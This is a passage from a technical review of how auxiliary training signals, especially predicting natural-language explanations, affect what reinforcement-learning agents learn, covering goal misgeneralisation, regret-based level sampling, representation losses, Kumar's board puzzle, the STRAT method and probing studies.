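Here R is a possible reward function, η(R) is its prior probability, and p(τ | R) is the probability of the trajectory for an agent that pursues R. A similar sum, p_dev(τ), covers policies that pursue no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward in the test and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. An agent that keeps bumping into the first obstacle does not meet the second condition, because hardly any goal would make that behaviour likely.

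In another experiment, which closely resembles the deconfounded test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the concept to any kind of learning, so it also covers agents that learn by imitation, like those of 2023.

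In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, with either one goal object or two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen. For about 90% of unseen pairs, a model that assigned one score to each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often, so the choices were fairly coherent. A designer who relies on an agent's natural preference for one feature therefore cannot assume that it will be the same as in someone else's experiment.

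Brown and Young also found that agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second one. If both goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features. This suggests that the timing of explanations matters. Lampinen's agents predicted explanations from the start, before they had learned to prefer any feature. Explanations about shape might help much less if an agent has already learned to earn its reward from colour.

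### Training on situations that separate the goals

An alternative to explaining the goal is to train the agent where pursuing the wrong goal earns no reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Nobody had to describe the coin, because an agent that ran past it lost the reward.

An agent may still learn a substitute goal when a small share of the training levels separates it from the true goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that a proportion α of the levels separates the two goals. An agent that perfectly pursues the substitute does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the optimum. If α is 0.01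 and training gets within 0.01 of the optimum, it may stop at this agent. The argument proves only that ordinary training can fail in this way.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three gridworlds and varied the share of levels in which the competing features did not predict the reward equally well, from 0.001% to 10%. In one gridworld, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. When levels were drawn at random, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

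To make better use of rare levels, they trained the agent preferentially on those with high regret:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The regret of policy π on level θ is the best possible return on that level minus the policy's expected return, V(π; θ). A mouse that runs to an empty corner gets nothing when it could have had nearly 1, so its regret is high. When the cheese is in the corner, its regret is close to zero. A program that looks for high regret therefore finds the separating levels without knowing what the mistaken goal is. In the corner maze, all versions of this method led to the right goal at α = 1%, where random sampling failed. The most advanced version, which could calculate the best possible return exactly, worked at every positive α tested. The method was less reliable with estimated returns, and in the game with keys and chests one version did worse than random sampling.

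Other kinds of data can also separate the goals. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot arm had to learn a preference about a laptop near a cup. No model learned from corrections to the arm's movements that the preference was about the laptop itself rather than that part of the table. One model did learn this once the training data showed the laptop in a different place.

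Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied networks that learn a reward function from human comparisons of behaviour. In some of their tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Because good runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, calm water predicts success, and the network may learn to reward standing still anywhere. Choosing the most informative runs for people to compare raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in one task with lava, though the statistical evidence across tasks was modest.

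All these remedies need situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour, and a correct reward or judgement in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both as assumptions. In Lampinen's confounded room, α was zero, so reward did not favour colour, shape or texture, but explanations still determined which one the agent used in 86% to 96% of test episodes. The main advantage of explanations is that they can work without situations that separate the goals. But they need someone who already knows which feature should count, whereas a search for high regret does not. Reward from separating situations also corrects an agent that uses the wrong feature, which explanation prediction does not do.

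Explanations also depend on feature values appearing in different combinations, which does not happen in the best-known cases of goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun the coin is always beside the end wall, so a head that predicts explanations could learn to output "coin" whenever the wall is visible. In the maze with the yellow line, "line" and "yellow" always apply to the same object. These games resemble the illustrative world that contains only red triangles and blue squares. Explanation prediction would probably do little in them unless the designer separated the goals anyway, for example by adding scenes with the coin in other places. The added scenes would not need a reward, because the explanation loss requires only a description of the coin, but no one seems to have tried this.

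Language can also do the separating itself if the learner's input already consists of named quantities. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had a robot learn a reward function from demonstrations and instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene are relevant. Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises any change in the predicted reward:

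L_mask = Σ_j (1 − m_j) · | r(s^(j)) − r(s) |

Here r is the learned reward function, s is the state of the scene, s^(j) is the same state with noise added to its j-th number, and m_j is 1 if that number is relevant and 0 if it is not. The full loss averages this sum over the demonstrations. The method outperformed earlier ones that used language by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. This loss directly discourages the network from depending on a wrong feature, whereas explanation prediction encourages it to encode the right one. Since the noise changes one number at a time, the loss should work even if two features always vary together in the demonstrations, but an agent that sees only pixels has no such list of numbers to change.

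### If the explanation is wrong

In the confounded room, only the sentences favoured one dimension over another, so the people who wrote the templates chose how the agents would generalise. If a designer wanted the agent to go by shape but used the colour template by mistake, training would be identical to that of the colour group, whose agents chose the unique colour 95.5% of the time. The designer could not detect the mistake from either loss, because the agent would earn full reward and predict its sentences correctly. In this sense, the experiment has already shown that a wrong explanation can steer an agent as well as a right one. Agents followed the sentences about colour somewhat more often than those about shape, though they already favoured colour without any explanation.

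Those sentences were still true of the objects, but consistently false ones might work just as well. Lampinen's agents knew no English at the start, so the usual meaning of a word made no difference to them. If the templates had swapped the words "triangle" and "square", the head would still have had to encode shape to get the words right. If they had used shape words for colours, the agents would presumably have learned to go by colour while producing sentences that a human reader would take to be about shape. By contrast, nothing in the image predicts randomly chosen sentences, and Lampinen and colleagues found no benefit from them in other versions of the task.

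No published experiment seems to have trained reinforcement-learning agents on deliberately false explanations in a confounded task. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) comes closest. It trained agents with helpful feedback, then gave them irrelevant or wrong advice at every step after training. They performed about as well as agents trained without language. This shows some robustness to bad advice in agents that have already learned the task, but it doesn't show how bad explanations would affect learning.

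The closest evidence that an explanation can determine which feature an agent uses comes from language models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses, by affordability for one model and by pro-American values for the other. They then fine-tuned both models on the same stated cheese preferences, and each model applied the explanation it had been given to new topics. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that such documents had less effect on untrained behaviours when they described the behaviour without demonstrating it.

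Researchers also don't know what happens when reward sometimes contradicts the explanation. Suppose colour and shape select the same object in 95% of training episodes, reward follows colour in the other 5%, and the explanations always name shape. An agent that goes by shape would lose up to 5% of its reward, and which feature it learned to use would probably depend on λ, the weight of the explanation loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, with reward alone, between 1% and 10% of levels had to separate the right goal from the wrong one for agents to learn it. A correct explanation should lower that threshold, and a wrong one should raise it. The code for the odd-one-out rooms is public, so researchers could measure both effects by varying the share of episodes in which colour and shape select different objects.

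## Do explanations help more than other extra training signals?

In the 2D odd-one-out room, Lampinen and colleagues compared predicting explanations with only one task-agnostic loss, reconstructing the input image, and found that predicting explanations helped agents far more. This comparison matters in practice because a task-agnostic loss takes its targets from the agent's own experience, so nobody has to write explanations. It also bears on why explanations work. A sentence such as "correct because it is uniquely striped" gives the network an additional target, information about the task, and words, and the benefit could come from any of these. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities further in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* by having agents predict the same hidden patterns in five forms.

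### What each loss makes a network encode

Image reconstruction adds a decoder, a network that turns the representation back into an image. The loss measures how far the decoder's output ô is from the observation o, for instance as the squared difference averaged over all n pixel values:

L_rec = (1/n) Σ_i (ô_i − o_i)²

The reconstruction loss is low only if the representation contains enough to redraw the picture. Every pixel counts the same, so large things count more than small ones. If a robot has to catch a ball in front of a television whose screen covers forty times as many pixels as the ball, the programme on the screen has forty times the weight. Echchahed and Castro describe a common failure in which the network may preserve the noise when the relevant features take up a small part of a noisy image. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) gives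 the same reason, that a loss on every pixel provides no incentive to discard distractors.

Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind popularised auxiliary losses in 2016 with an agent called UNREAL. One extra head predicted from a few recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Other heads estimated how much each action would help change the pixels in each region of the screen. A target based on pixel changes favours things that move or that the agent can affect, and excludes static scenery. It would still include a flickering lamp, even if the lamp were irrelevant to the task.

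Reward prediction is not strictly task-agnostic, since the reward depends on the task. Echchahed and Castro note that it guides the encoder towards features needed for estimating the return, provided that rewards are not too rare. It would probably add little in the odd-one-out room. A prediction head that cannot recognise uniqueness minimises its loss by predicting a 25% chance of success for every choice, which gives an average loss of 0.56. The reward target does not show which feature would reduce that loss.

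Contrastive losses do without a decoder. They train the encoder to give similar vectors to observations that belong together and dissimilar vectors to the rest:

L_con = − log [ exp(sim(x, x⁺)) / ( exp(sim(x, x⁺)) + Σ_i exp(sim(x, x_i⁻)) ) ]

Here x is the representation of one observation, x⁺ that of a related observation, each x_i⁻ that of an unrelated one, and sim a measure of similarity such as the dot product. With three unrelated observations and all similarities equal, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If the similarity to the related observation is 2 higher than the others, the loss falls to 0.34. CURL, a well-known method, makes the related observation by cropping the same image in two random ways. Other methods use frames close together in time.

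The choice of related pairs determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Researchers often alter an image's colours, which teaches the encoder to give a scene the same vector under different lighting. In the odd-one-out room, that would remove colour information the agent needs. Even with better pairs, an encoder can reach a low loss without representing texture, because the positions and colours of the four objects are usually enough to tell one room from another.

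Self-predictive losses have the network predict its own future representation:

L_self = ‖ f(x_t, a_t) − x′_{t+1} ‖²

The predictor f is a small network that receives the current representation and the action. The target x′_{t+1} is the representation of the next observation, usually computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Because the encoder doesn't have to preserve enough information to reproduce pixels, it can leave out unpredictable detail. But it can also make the loss zero by giving every observation the same vector, which is useless. Researchers prevent this collapse by using the slow copy, blocking the gradient through the target, or adding a second target such as reward. The loss then favours features whose future the network can predict from the present and the action, such as the position and speed of a robot's limbs. It does not obviously reward encoding the texture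 of four objects that stand still, since a vector that tracked only the agent's own position would be just as predictable.

Some losses use information about the task without needing anyone to describe it. Bisimulation metrics define the distance between two situations by what follows from them:

d(x_i, x_j) = max_a [ |R(x_i, a) − R(x_j, a)| + γ · W(x_i, x_j, a) ]

R is the reward for action a, and W is the distance, also measured with d, between the situations that the action is likely to lead to. Training then places situations with the same consequences close together, so a change of wallpaper doesn't change the vector. But the metric gets all its information from the reward. Echchahed and Castro warn that when rewards are rare, most situations look alike and the representation can collapse. In Lampinen's confounded room, such a metric could not favour any one of colour, shape or texture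 over the others.

### The same loss helps in one environment and harms in another

Recent results for these losses vary widely between environments. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) added a self-predictive loss to a new algorithm, then tested the effect of removing it on simulated control tasks. The loss had a small effect on average, but it was crucial for learning in some environments and made the agent worse in others. It mattered more when each round of training used about 33,000 steps of experience than when it used 131,000. Voelcker and colleagues suspect that the loss helps retain information when the reward is uninformative and interferes with learning when the reward is already informative. They advise practitioners to try it on their own problem.

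Results also vary with visual clutter. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) compares three losses in agents that learn a model of their environment: image reconstruction, self-prediction, and a loss based on predicting small patches of future images. With plain backgrounds, all three led to similar final performance. When a natural video played behind the robot, the agent with reconstruction made no significant progress, because the video dominated its loss. With the video playing, the patch-based loss did much better than the other two on every task. The paper suggests that the encoder can satisfy the self-prediction loss by representing the motion in the video.

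The way a loss connects to the network matters too. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, combined self-prediction with prediction of the next image and tested the result on 28 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid body run. They then removed or changed one part at a time:

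| Version of the agent | Mean score (maximum 1,000) | Mean relative to an older agent (= 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 626 | 5.05 |
| Without next-image prediction | 615 | 4.29 |
| Without self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 |
| Self-prediction acting directly on the shared representation | 597 | 3.73 |

The last column gives more weight to hard tasks, where the older agent scored close to nothing. In the complete version, two small layers separate the self-predictive loss from the representation that the other heads use. Without these layers, adding self-prediction lowered the raw average but still raised the relative score. Liu and colleagues suspect that the loss constrains the shared representation too tightly. On a set of Atari games, the complete agent averaged 0.81, where 1 is human performance, below the 0.90 and 0.93 of two earlier methods that each rely mainly on one of the two predictions.

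Given such a record, a failure of one task-agnostic loss on one task says little about how another would do there.

### Image reconstruction against explanations

The image in the 2D room has 99 by 99 pixels with three colour values each, so the reconstruction loss gives the network 29,403 target values at every step. A property explanation identifies one of 5,016 kinds of object, or about 12 bits of information, and the agent has to predict the explanation only when standing next to an object. Yet agents trained with reconstruction alone stayed at 61.9%, while agents that also predicted explanations reached 91.3%.

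Lampinen and colleagues also removed the reconstruction loss. Agents that predicted explanations still learned the task, while those that did not still fell well short. This test had only two training runs per condition. The 3D room provides better evidence that the benefit of explanations does not depend on reconstruction. The researchers had switched the reconstruction loss off there, and three runs with explanations still averaged 92.7%.

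Clutter, the usual reason reconstruction fails, can't explain the failure here, because the picture shows only a wall, the agent and four objects. But each object covers just 81 of the image's 9,801 pixels, or 0.8%, and Lampinen and colleagues averaged the reconstruction loss over all pixels. If the decoder had no information about one object and gave every pixel in it a middling value, the total loss would rise by at most 0.006. An uninformed guess at the word for that object's texture adds 0.059 after weighting, ten times as much. The two losses differ in how often they apply, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the smaller target, the words, put more pressure on the agent to learn the features it was missing.

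The form of the target probably also matters. A network can redraw a red striped triangle and a blue striped square by storing each as a patch of coloured pixels, without learning any feature the two share. The word for their texture is the same, so predicting it favours a feature that responds to stripes of any colour, which the policy needs to notice that two objects match. The reward explanations also include words for the relation itself, such as "uniquely" striped, which no individual pixel shows.

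Lampinen and colleagues conclude that explanations do more than increase the amount of supervision. Their experiment supports this by comparison with image reconstruction in a single 2D environment, but the conclusion may not hold for other task-agnostic losses, such as the contrastive and self-predictive ones they did not test. They also tuned the weight of the explanation loss for each experiment but do not report tuning the reconstruction weight, which was 1. A higher reconstruction weight, or a loss that counted object pixels more heavily, might have helped the baseline. They mention that agents might learn these tasks without explanations if they were also trained to build a generative model of their surroundings, a more demanding kind of task-agnostic loss. Not all studies of explanation prediction include a comparison with another training signal. Nasir and colleagues, for example,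 compared their templated rationales only with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Teaching the properties with an easier task

Lampinen and colleagues used a curriculum to test whether the agents only needed to learn what red, striped and triangular objects look like, which explanations might be just one of many ways to teach. In half of the episodes, the agent received a word such as "red" as an instruction and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. The four objects in these episodes differed in every respect, so there was no odd one out. In the other half, the instruction was "find the odd one out" and the agent faced the usual puzzle.

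Agents given these lessons did not learn the puzzle noticeably faster than agents given neither lessons nor explanations. The researchers first suspected that the two tasks interfered with each other because they shared a single policy head. They repeated the experiment with separate heads and got much the same result. They ran each version twice.

The agents in this experiment received the same property words as the others, but as inputs. Exposure to words that matter for the task was therefore not enough. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better because they relate to what the agent is doing when the properties matter.

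The lessons may also have fallen short simply because they gave the agent less information. A lesson about "red" yields one reward, which depends on one property of the chosen object, whereas a property explanation covers all four properties every time the agent walks up to an object. The lessons also took up half of the training episodes. The control shows that this exercise could not replace explanations, but one with denser feedback might do better.

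### Five targets for one hidden pattern

Kumar and colleagues' puzzle resembles a one-player game of Battleships. The agent faces a 4-by-4 board of tiles, all covered except one red tile. It uncovers one tile at a time and has to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. A red tile earns 1 point and a white tile loses 1. The last red tile earns 5, and choosing a tile that is already uncovered loses 2. Playing well depends on guessing the pattern. For example, a player who has found two red tiles side by side might guess that the pattern is a line.

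Kumar and colleagues got the patterns from 272 participants. Each participant saw boards with one tile covered and chose the colour that would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The next participant received the completed board with another tile covered, and the chain continued until every tile had been covered 15 times. Over many choices, this process turns a random board into one that people find natural. The researchers ran 100 of these chains and used the 500 most probable boards.

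They also needed statistically similar boards that did not come from people. They trained a neural network to fill in the covered tiles of the human boards, which it did with over 99% accuracy, and then used it to generate boards by the same procedure. These control boards had about as many red tiles as the human boards (7.4 on average, versus 8.4), but people found them harder to play.

Every agent trained on human boards and then played new human and control boards. The score compared the number of white tiles it uncovered with the results of a simple rule that picks at random among the covered tiles next to a known red one. Agents trained with reward alone did better on the control boards, although they had never trained on them, while people did better on the human boards. The agents had evidently learned some regularities of the human boards, but not the ones that people use.

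Kumar and colleagues then added an auxiliary loss:

L = L_PPO + c · (1/n) Σ_i (ψ̂_i − ψ_i)²

L_PPO is the loss from reward, ψ is a vector of n numbers that describes the hidden board, ψ̂ is the agent's prediction of ψ, and c is a weight. The agent makes this prediction from its encoder's output while most of the board is still covered, so it has to infer the pattern from what it has uncovered. If the description is a sentence, ψ is a sentence embedding, which is 768 numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the text. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Unlike Lampinen's agents, these agents did not generate words, but their targets reflected what the language model had learned from a large amount of text.

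The experiment compared five targets:

- **Human descriptions.** Other participants described each board in enough detail for someone to reproduce it. Each board received 9 to 12 descriptions from different people, who often mentioned lines, shapes or letters.
- **Literal sentences.** A template listed the row and column of every red tile.
- **Programs from basic commands.** A system called DreamCoder searched for short programs that draw the board by moving a pen forward, turning it, and lifting or lowering it.
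- **Programs with learned commands.** DreamCoder also turned pieces that recurred in successful programs into new commands, for instance one that draws a U shape.
- **The board itself.** The target was the colours of all 16 tiles.

For the programs, ψ came from the last hidden layer of the network that guides DreamCoder's search, so the agent did not predict the program text. Kumar and colleagues trained 15 agents for each target:

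| Target | Performance on human boards compared with control boards |
|---|---|
| None (reward only) | Worse (p < 0.0001) |
| The board itself | No significant difference (p = 0.252) |
| Literal sentences | Worse (p = 0.0016) |
| Human descriptions | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Programs from basic commands | Slightly better, not significant (p = 0.11) |
| Programs with learned commands | Better (p < 0.0001) |

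Agents trained to predict the board itself or the literal sentences played better on both kinds of board. Agents trained to predict human descriptions improved only on human boards, where they did best of all, and did worse on control boards than agents trained with reward alone (p = 0.021). Programs with learned commands had a similar selective effect. As a further control, agents were trained on targets from an ordinary network that had learned to fill in missing tiles, and they improved on both kinds of board.

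Designers do not always want a selective benefit. Human descriptions made the agents more like people, including where people do badly. If the test had been mostly control boards, the literal sentences would have been the better choice.

Agents with an additional target may have outperformed reward-only agents partly because of their training settings. Kumar and colleagues searched for good settings separately for the two groups and ended up with quite different ones, such as a batch size of 256 with an additional target and 16 without. The five targets shared one set of settings, so comparisons among them do not have this problem.

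The agent sees a mostly covered board and learns to predict the uncovered one, so an agent that predicted it perfectly would have solved the puzzle. Kumar and colleagues describe this prediction as equivalent to an autoencoder loss, which trains a network to reproduce its own input, but here the target contains the solution, which is missing from the input. Its success is therefore no evidence that task-agnostic losses work as well as descriptions. Board prediction is a better test of whether the form of task information matters when the content is complete.

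### Do the words matter, or only the information in them?

The amount of supervision explains little by itself about why explanations help. Image reconstruction gave Lampinen's agents at least as much supervision as explanations did but helped them less, and sentences drawn at random from other rooms had no benefit. The two studies fit better with the view that a training target helps when it carries information relevant to the task. In Kumar's puzzle, all the targets described the hidden board, and even the most literal ones improved play.

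Relevance alone does not explain why the targets in that puzzle had different effects. A description of the board can omit information about its tiles but cannot add any. It does, however, change which boards count as similar. A board with a red top row differs from one with a red bottom row in eight of the 16 tiles, but from a board with two red tiles in the top row and two scattered elsewhere in only four. The scattered board is therefore the closer match by tiles, although a person would call both rows a horizontal line. Learning to predict "horizontal line" trains an agent to treat the two rows alike, which learning to predict tiles does not.

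Such groupings can come from language or from DreamCoder's learned commands. Kumar and colleagues found that boards with short human descriptions also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could add its own commands. They conclude that the level of abstraction matters more than whether the target comes from language or from a program. Literal sentences had no selective effect, even though they are also language.

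In that last result, the literal sentences may have failed partly because of the encoder. The language model that embedded them learned from ordinary text and may represent a list of row and column numbers poorly. Kumar and colleagues also concede that template sentences could work as well as human ones if someone built the right abstractions into them.

The words themselves are unlikely to have mattered in Lampinen's experiments, since the agents knew no English at the start. The vocabulary had one entry for each property value, and a phrase like "horizontal-striped" counted as a single word, so a property explanation was effectively four labels in a fixed order. Lampinen and colleagues accept that non-linguistic labels for abstract task features could probably work just as well, and they cite two precedents. In the game Alchemy, where the agent must work out hidden causal rules, predicting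 task-relevant features improved performance. In a test of abstract reasoning, a network learned better when it also predicted a label that encoded part of the rule behind each puzzle.

A neural network can also invent useful labels. In *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025) trained one network to sort images into 20 broad categories and a second to invent additional labels for the same images. They rewarded the second network when its labels improved the first one's accuracy. The first network's accuracy was 76.2% with invented labels, 75.5% with additional labels made by people, and 71.9% with no additional labels. However, every training image came with the right answer. An agent in the odd-one-out room gets much less feedback, so a label-inventing network would have much less information to learn from.

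The case for language may then be mostly practical. Researchers who use labels have to decide beforehand which features to label, while people who describe a board supply suitable concepts themselves. Kumar and colleagues paid $1,844 for descriptions of 500 boards, at 31 to 41 cents per description. They warn that the cost could become prohibitive in larger environments, where people can describe only a small share of the possible situations.

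An experiment in Lampinen's 2D room could test the three explanations separately. One group of agents would predict the usual property sentences, and a second would predict the same four properties as numbered categories, using four separate heads. A third would predict true sentences of the same length about something irrelevant, such as a picture on the wall with its own colour, shape and texture. Further groups would use contrastive, self-predictive and reconstruction losses. Researchers would tune the loss weight and learning rate for each group. If numbered categories worked as well as sentences and sentences about the picture did not help, the benefit would come from task-relevant information. If sentences about the picture also helped, almost any kind of supervision would be enough. The same groups could train in the confounded room, where category labels for shape should steer agents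 towards shape as reliably as sentences about shape did.

That design would leave open whether words help when the targets come from a pretrained language model. For Kumar's boards, researchers could ask people to sort the patterns into piles without naming or describing them, then train agents to predict which pile a board belongs to. The piles would reflect human abstractions but contain no language. If agents learned as much from the piles as from descriptions, that would show that the benefit comes from the grouping. Any remaining advantage of the descriptions might come from language itself.

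## What changes inside the agent's network?

Training an agent to predict sentences makes the facts in those sentences easier to read out of its representation. Nasir and colleagues measured this in their gridworld study, and also found that the representation kept using more of its available dimensions. Showing that the agent acts on this information is harder. Nobody seems to have tested this by editing the representation of an agent trained on explanations, though researchers have done so with agents trained on other signals.

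### Encoding a feature without using it

Three kinds of evidence help show what an agent has learned. A behavioural test, such as the deconfounded test, shows which feature drives an agent's choices, but not how the network arrives at them. If a probe can predict a variable, such as the shape of the nearest object, from the frozen representation, the representation encodes that variable. Measures of dimensionality show how many independent directions the representation uses, but not what those directions represent.

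*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a tiny example of a network that encodes a variable without using it.

 The network adds three numbers, i, j and k, and its hidden layer has three units:

h_1 = i + j,  h_2 = i + j + k,  h_3 = k

The output is 0·h_1 + 1·h_2 + 0·h_3. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from h_1, but that doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. Changing h_1 from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9, because h_1's output weight is zero.

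Trained networks behave similarly. In the controlled tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes extracted properties with high accuracy even when the task did not require those properties. A flexible probe may also succeed by learning the variable itself. Researchers check for this with a control task that uses random labels. In Hewitt and Liang's version, as described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they subtracted a probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on real ones.

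How strongly a network encodes a feature is also an unreliable guide to the feature's importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to identify one easy and one hard feature of its input, both without error on new examples. The easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. The order of learning explained part of this gap, which narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the underlying experiments, found that the order hardly changed each feature's role in the output.

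This matters for explanation prediction, which teaches hard features such as texture early. An agent trained this way might represent texture more strongly than another agent that relies on it just as much. *Representation biases* therefore uses a stricter standard, under which a pattern of activity represents something only if researchers can reliably decode the information from it and changing the pattern alters behaviour in the expected way.

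### The sentences come first

Lampinen and colleagues (2022) tracked how the explanation loss fell early in training for agents that predicted both kinds of explanation (five runs) and for agents that predicted only one (two runs for each kind). The agents learned property explanations faster than reward explanations, because a reward explanation such as "correct because it is uniquely striped" depends on comparing the objects. But they had largely learned even the reward explanations before they mastered the task.

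This order fits the claim that sentences make the task's abstractions learnable first, so that the policy only has to use them. But the agent might learn to predict the sentences first even if they did nothing for the policy, because the explanation loss supplies the correct word at every position, while the reward is a single number per episode. Part of the early fall in the loss also comes from learning grammar. A head that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 vocabulary entries has a loss of 6.9 per word, or 48 for the seven words of a property explanation. Once it has learned the fixed words and the possible values at each position, the loss is about 8.5, a reduction of more than 80% before the head can tell one object from another. Randomly chosen sentences have the same grammar and didn't help the policy, so any benefit must come from the rest of the fall. The published curves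 add the losses for all the words together, so they don't show that part separately.

Researchers could test the claim by switching off the explanation loss once it is low. This would show whether agents must keep predicting the explanations to master the task or only need to learn them early. Probing the network at regular intervals during training could also show whether texture can be decoded from it before the agents start using texture to choose, but the 2022 paper reports no such probes.

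### A running description of the agent's own state

Nasir and colleagues did probe their agents. They tested their method, STRAT (State-Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task), in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of gridworld tasks. Each task has a goal, such as holding a certain object, and rules for how objects turn into other objects when the agent brings them together. The agent isn't told the goal or the rules. It sees a 5-by-5 window of a 9-by-9 grid, has six actions and gets up to 243 steps. The reward for succeeding at step t is 1 − 0.9·t/243, or about 0.63 at step 100, and the reward for failing is zero.

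At every step, STRAT trains the agent to output a text of five lines, which state:

- its position on the grid and the direction it is facing
- the goal
- the current subgoal
- its previous action, and whether this brought it closer to success, took it farther away or made no difference
- what it is carrying

The simulator fills in most of this from its own records. A program finds the subgoals by working backwards from the goal through the hidden rules. The last action counts as having brought the agent closer if the return estimated by the agent's own value head rose by more than a small threshold. Replacing this estimate with a geometric distance or the length of the shortest path made little difference.

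The text has 90 tokens (words, numbers and punctuation), of which 24 are variable slots and 66 never change. The loss is the average over all of them:

L_ST = − (1/90) Σ_j log p(w_j)

Nasir and colleagues added it with a weight of 1 to the loss of PPO, their baseline. As in Lampinen's experiments, the policy never receives the text as input. The 60 tasks fall into four families of 15, and each agent trained for 10 million steps, with ten runs per task:

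| Family | What the agent has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Placed (easy) | Reach or hold an object that is already there | Both methods do equally well |
| Go-hold (medium) | Produce an object by walking and picking things up, then reach or hold it | STRAT is better on every task |
| Beside (hard) | Produce an object in the same way, then put one object beside another | STRAT is better on 40% of tasks; both fail on the rest |
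| Align (hardest) | Line up two objects at an earlier step to produce a new one | Both methods fail |

By this breakdown, STRAT had an advantage on 21 of the 60 tasks, fewer than the "most" mentioned in the paper's introduction. The failures on the hardest family show a limit of this kind of auxiliary loss. The agent gets no reward for lining up two objects, so unless it happens to complete the whole chain, its policy has no reward to learn from, however well the representation describes the situation.

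Nasir and colleagues then removed parts of the text and retrained the agents on two medium tasks. With only the goal and subgoal lines, agents earned an average return of around 0.1. Agents without the position line also did significantly worse than those with the full text. Agents that predicted only their position and the effect of their last action did well, as did agents that predicted everything except the action line. Nasir and colleagues conclude that all parts of the text are needed, but on one of the two tasks, both of these shorter versions earned a higher average return than the full text, which contradicts that conclusion.

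The goal line may have done little because it was always the same. If each agent trained on a single task with a fixed goal, as the separate learning curves suggest, the head could memorise the goal without using the representation. The agent's position changes from step to step, and the agent has to infer it from a narrow view and its own movements, so predicting it trains the memory. If this is right, text helps when it describes something that varies and that the agent cannot see directly, but two tasks from one family are weak evidence for a general rule about which lines matter.

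### What became readable

A probe's accuracy can hide how accessible a variable is. Two probes may both reach 95%, one after 100 examples and the other after 10,000. Nasir and colleagues therefore used minimum description length probing, which measures how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the representations. They divided the data into blocks, with the first holding 0.2% of it and later ones growing by doubling. After training the probe on the blocks so far, they counted the bits it needed for the next:

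L = − Σ_i log₂ p_i(y_{i+1} | x_{i+1})

Here x_{i+1} and y_{i+1} are the representations and labels in block i+1, and p_i is the probe trained on the blocks before it. The compression ratio is the length of a code that treats all labels as equally likely, divided by L. For 10,000 yes-or-no labels, that code takes 10,000 bits, so if L is 2,500 bits, the ratio is 4. The ratio is high when the probe learns to predict a variable from few examples.

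They applied this to 40 checkpoints from each training run. With STRAT, it became steadily easier to read from the network whether the target was in view and which subgoal phase the agent had reached. With PPO, neither became readable to any notable extent. Agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal also did not learn to encode whether the target was in view.

The result for subgoals is the weaker of the two. The text includes the current subgoal, so the loss trained the network to encode it, and easy readout mainly confirms that this training worked. The text does not mention whether the target is in view, so the network must have combined what it saw with information about the target. However, encoding the target's visibility did not guarantee good play. Agents without the position line encoded it steadily better over training but were among those that did significantly worse in the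 ablation.

Nasir and colleagues also measured dimensionality. The effective rank of a set of representations is

erank = exp( − Σ_i p_i log p_i ),  with p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

The singular values σ_i measure how far the representations spread out in each independent direction. If they spread equally in ten directions, the effective rank is 10. If they spread in only two, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.4. A low effective rank limits how well the network can represent differences between situations. A related measure is the number of dormant units, those whose average activation is below 2.5% of their layer's average. Effective rank collapsed in PPO but not in STRAT, which had no dormant units.

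### Other reasons for the same results

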